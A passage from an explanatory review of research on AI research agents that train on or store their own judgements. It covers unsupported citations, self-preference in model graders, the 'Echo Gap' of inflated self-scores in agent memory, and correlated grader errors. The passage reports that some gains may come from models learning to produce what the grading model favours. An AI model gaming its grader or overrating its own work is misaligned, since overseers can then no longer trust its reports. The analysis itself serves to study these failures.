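| gpt-researcher, Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2% | 52.4% | 28.9 | 33.9 |
| gpt-researcher, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.1% | 66.2% | 32.0 | 35.9 |

By this measure, hallucination (meaning unsupported statements) became less common in all four cases. Yet 34% to 81% of the citations were still invalid after training. The test is also lenient because, under its instructions, a statement counts as supported even if the source contains only part of what the statement says.

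The share of citations that are valid does not account for claims without a citation. Suppose an agent writes a report with 40 claims and cites sources for 10 of them, and 4 of those citations are valid. After training, it writes a report with 60 claims and again cites sources for 10, but now 6 of the citations are valid. The share of valid citations has risen from 40% to 60%, but the number of claims without a valid citation has grown from 36 to 54. Zhu and colleagues do not report a count of false claims.

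The overall score is even less informative about hallucination. With gpt-researcher and Qwen2.5-7B, training with DPO instead of SCORE gave nearly the same overall score (35.9), but only 30.8% of the citations were valid, a lower share than before training. GPT-5.2 both adjusted the rules during training and did the final grading, so some of SCORE's gain may come from learning to produce what GPT-5.2 scores highly.

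In discussing longer training, Zhu and colleagues report that with more training questions, entropy collapsed early and the reward rose and then fell. They conclude that factual accuracy declined and that intrinsic rewards eventually "amplify self-reinforcing hallucinations", citing He and colleagues. They support this with curves for entropy and reward, not a measurement of factual accuracy, and He and colleagues ran their experiments on mathematics. The collapse does match those experiments. It came sooner with more data, and training collapsed with 10 reports per question but not with 8. Zhu and colleagues trained their Qwen model on just 255 questions.

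### When models favour their own writing

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that language models used as judges are biased towards their own output, longer answers, and answers in certain positions in a list. A model that grades its own output can also raise its grades without improving the output.

Part of this bias cancels in SCORE because the same model writes all eight reports and GRPO compares each one with the group. If the evaluator adds the same half point to every report's total score, the advantages do not change. The bias does harm when it differs between reports in the group. If seven reports make a false claim that the evaluator would also make, and the eighth contradicts it, the evaluator may give the correct report a lower score. Requiring the evaluator to search helps only if it looks up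 that claim and grades according to what it finds.

Zhu and colleagues base their method on the finding that models which write better reports also grade better, so a weak writer is likely to be a weak grader. In the mathematics experiments by Tan, Yuan and colleagues, rewarding answers that a language model judged correct made the trained model much less accurate.

### The Echo Gap

An agent can also reinforce its errors without any change to its parameters. Some agents save each finished task in memory with a score for how well it went, then look up similar tasks later. Without an answer key, the score usually comes from the agent itself or another language model. Asadolahi and colleagues describe a problem they call the Echo Gap, in which wrong answers get scores that are too high and the agent relies most on the most overrated ones.

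For memory i, let Uᵢ be its true value (1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong), rᵢ the score the agent gave it, bᵢ = rᵢ − Uᵢ the inflation, and nᵢ how often the memory influences later work. The Echo Gap exists when, among wrong memories,

average of bᵢ > 0 and covariance of bᵢ and nᵢ > 0.

Asadolahi and colleagues prove how much inflation increases the influence of wrong memories. Suppose the agent retrieves a memory with a probability proportional to exp(score/T), where a smaller T favours high scores more strongly. With W wrong memories scored b instead of 0, and R right ones scored 1, the share of retrievals that go to wrong memories grows by a factor of

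e^(b/T) × (W + R e^(1/T)) ÷ (W e^(b/T) + R e^(1/T)).

With 10 wrong memories, 90 right ones, b = 0.8 and T = 0.5, this factor is 4.7. Wrong memories rise from 1.5% to 6.9% of retrievals.

Many agents ignore the score when retrieving memories and look only for similar tasks. The factor is then 1, but inflation can still do harm if the agent sees the score and trusts highly rated memories more. If it gives a memory marked 0.8 three times the weight of one marked 0, inflation triples the influence of each wrong memory. The theorem compares two fixed sets of memories, so by itself it does not show that errors keep growing. Asadolahi and colleagues base that claim on a separate analysis of how new memories build on old ones.

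A second grader helps correct an inflated score only if its mistakes differ from the first one's. If the agent and the checker both wrongly believe that the bridge opened in 1932, the checker confirms the inflated score. According to Asadolahi and colleagues, a checker's score Vᵢ should correlate strongly with the truth Uᵢ, and its error, Vᵢ − Uᵢ, should correlate as little as possible with the inflation bᵢ. They prove that a signal must meet this condition to correct the inflation.

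In these tests, using stronger graders or graders from other model families did not make the graders' errors independent enough of the agent's. The stronger graders were more accurate, but their errors still correlated with the agent's. Looking up a fact, or running a program to see whether it works, produces errors of a different kind.

On this measure, a modest correlation between graders' errors is not in itself evidence of shared false beliefs. Suppose half the memories are right, and two graders each independently misjudge a random 20% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Their errors over all memories will still have a correlation of 0.2, because both graders can only overrate wrong memories and underrate right ones. Calculating the correlation separately for right and wrong memories would be clearer.

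Asadolahi and colleagues ran their main test on BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns questions into SQL database queries and a program checks the results. They compared an agent without memory, one that graded its own memories, and one that used LUCID, their method for lowering inflated scores without seeing the right answers.

| Agent | Correct queries |
|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 54.0% |
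| Memory corrected by LUCID | 56.9% |

The agent was still slightly more accurate with self-graded memory than with no memory, so here the Echo Gap reduced the benefit of memory without causing a net loss. Asadolahi and colleagues also report inflated scores in memories of factual questions, but we can't use the gain from correcting scores on BIRD to estimate how much correction would reduce false statements in a report. A false memory is also easier to fix than a false belief in the model's parameters, because someone who finds it can delete it.

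### From small models to frontier systems

The models in these training experiments have 3 to 32 billion parameters. In 2025, Lu and colleagues noted that companies had disclosed little about how they designed and trained agents such as OpenAI's Deep Research, xAI's Grok-3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-Researcher. Without knowing what a company rewards, outsiders cannot tell whether its agents train on their own judgements, on checked answers or on both.

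Small models can be a useful guide for some tasks, since a small trained model can match a recent frontier system at a specific task. After self-play, SearchMaster's 27-billion-parameter model scored 72.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed collection of documents, compared with 70.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, and one search test is weak evidence about long reports.

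The algebra of the rewards does not depend on the size of the model. But scale may change how often the model's most common answer is false, how often the agent finds the right page, and how far a grader shares the writer's mistakes. These quantities determine whether training reduces errors or reinforces them, so they need to be measured on the system in question.

A stronger agent probably finds the right page more often and starts with fewer false beliefs. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so a second frontier model may be a less independent check than its accuracy suggests. The gains from self-play training also varied too irregularly with size to extend to models many times larger. Search Self-play added 8.0 points for the 7B instruction-tuned model, 2.1 for the 14B one and 3.4 for the 32B one.
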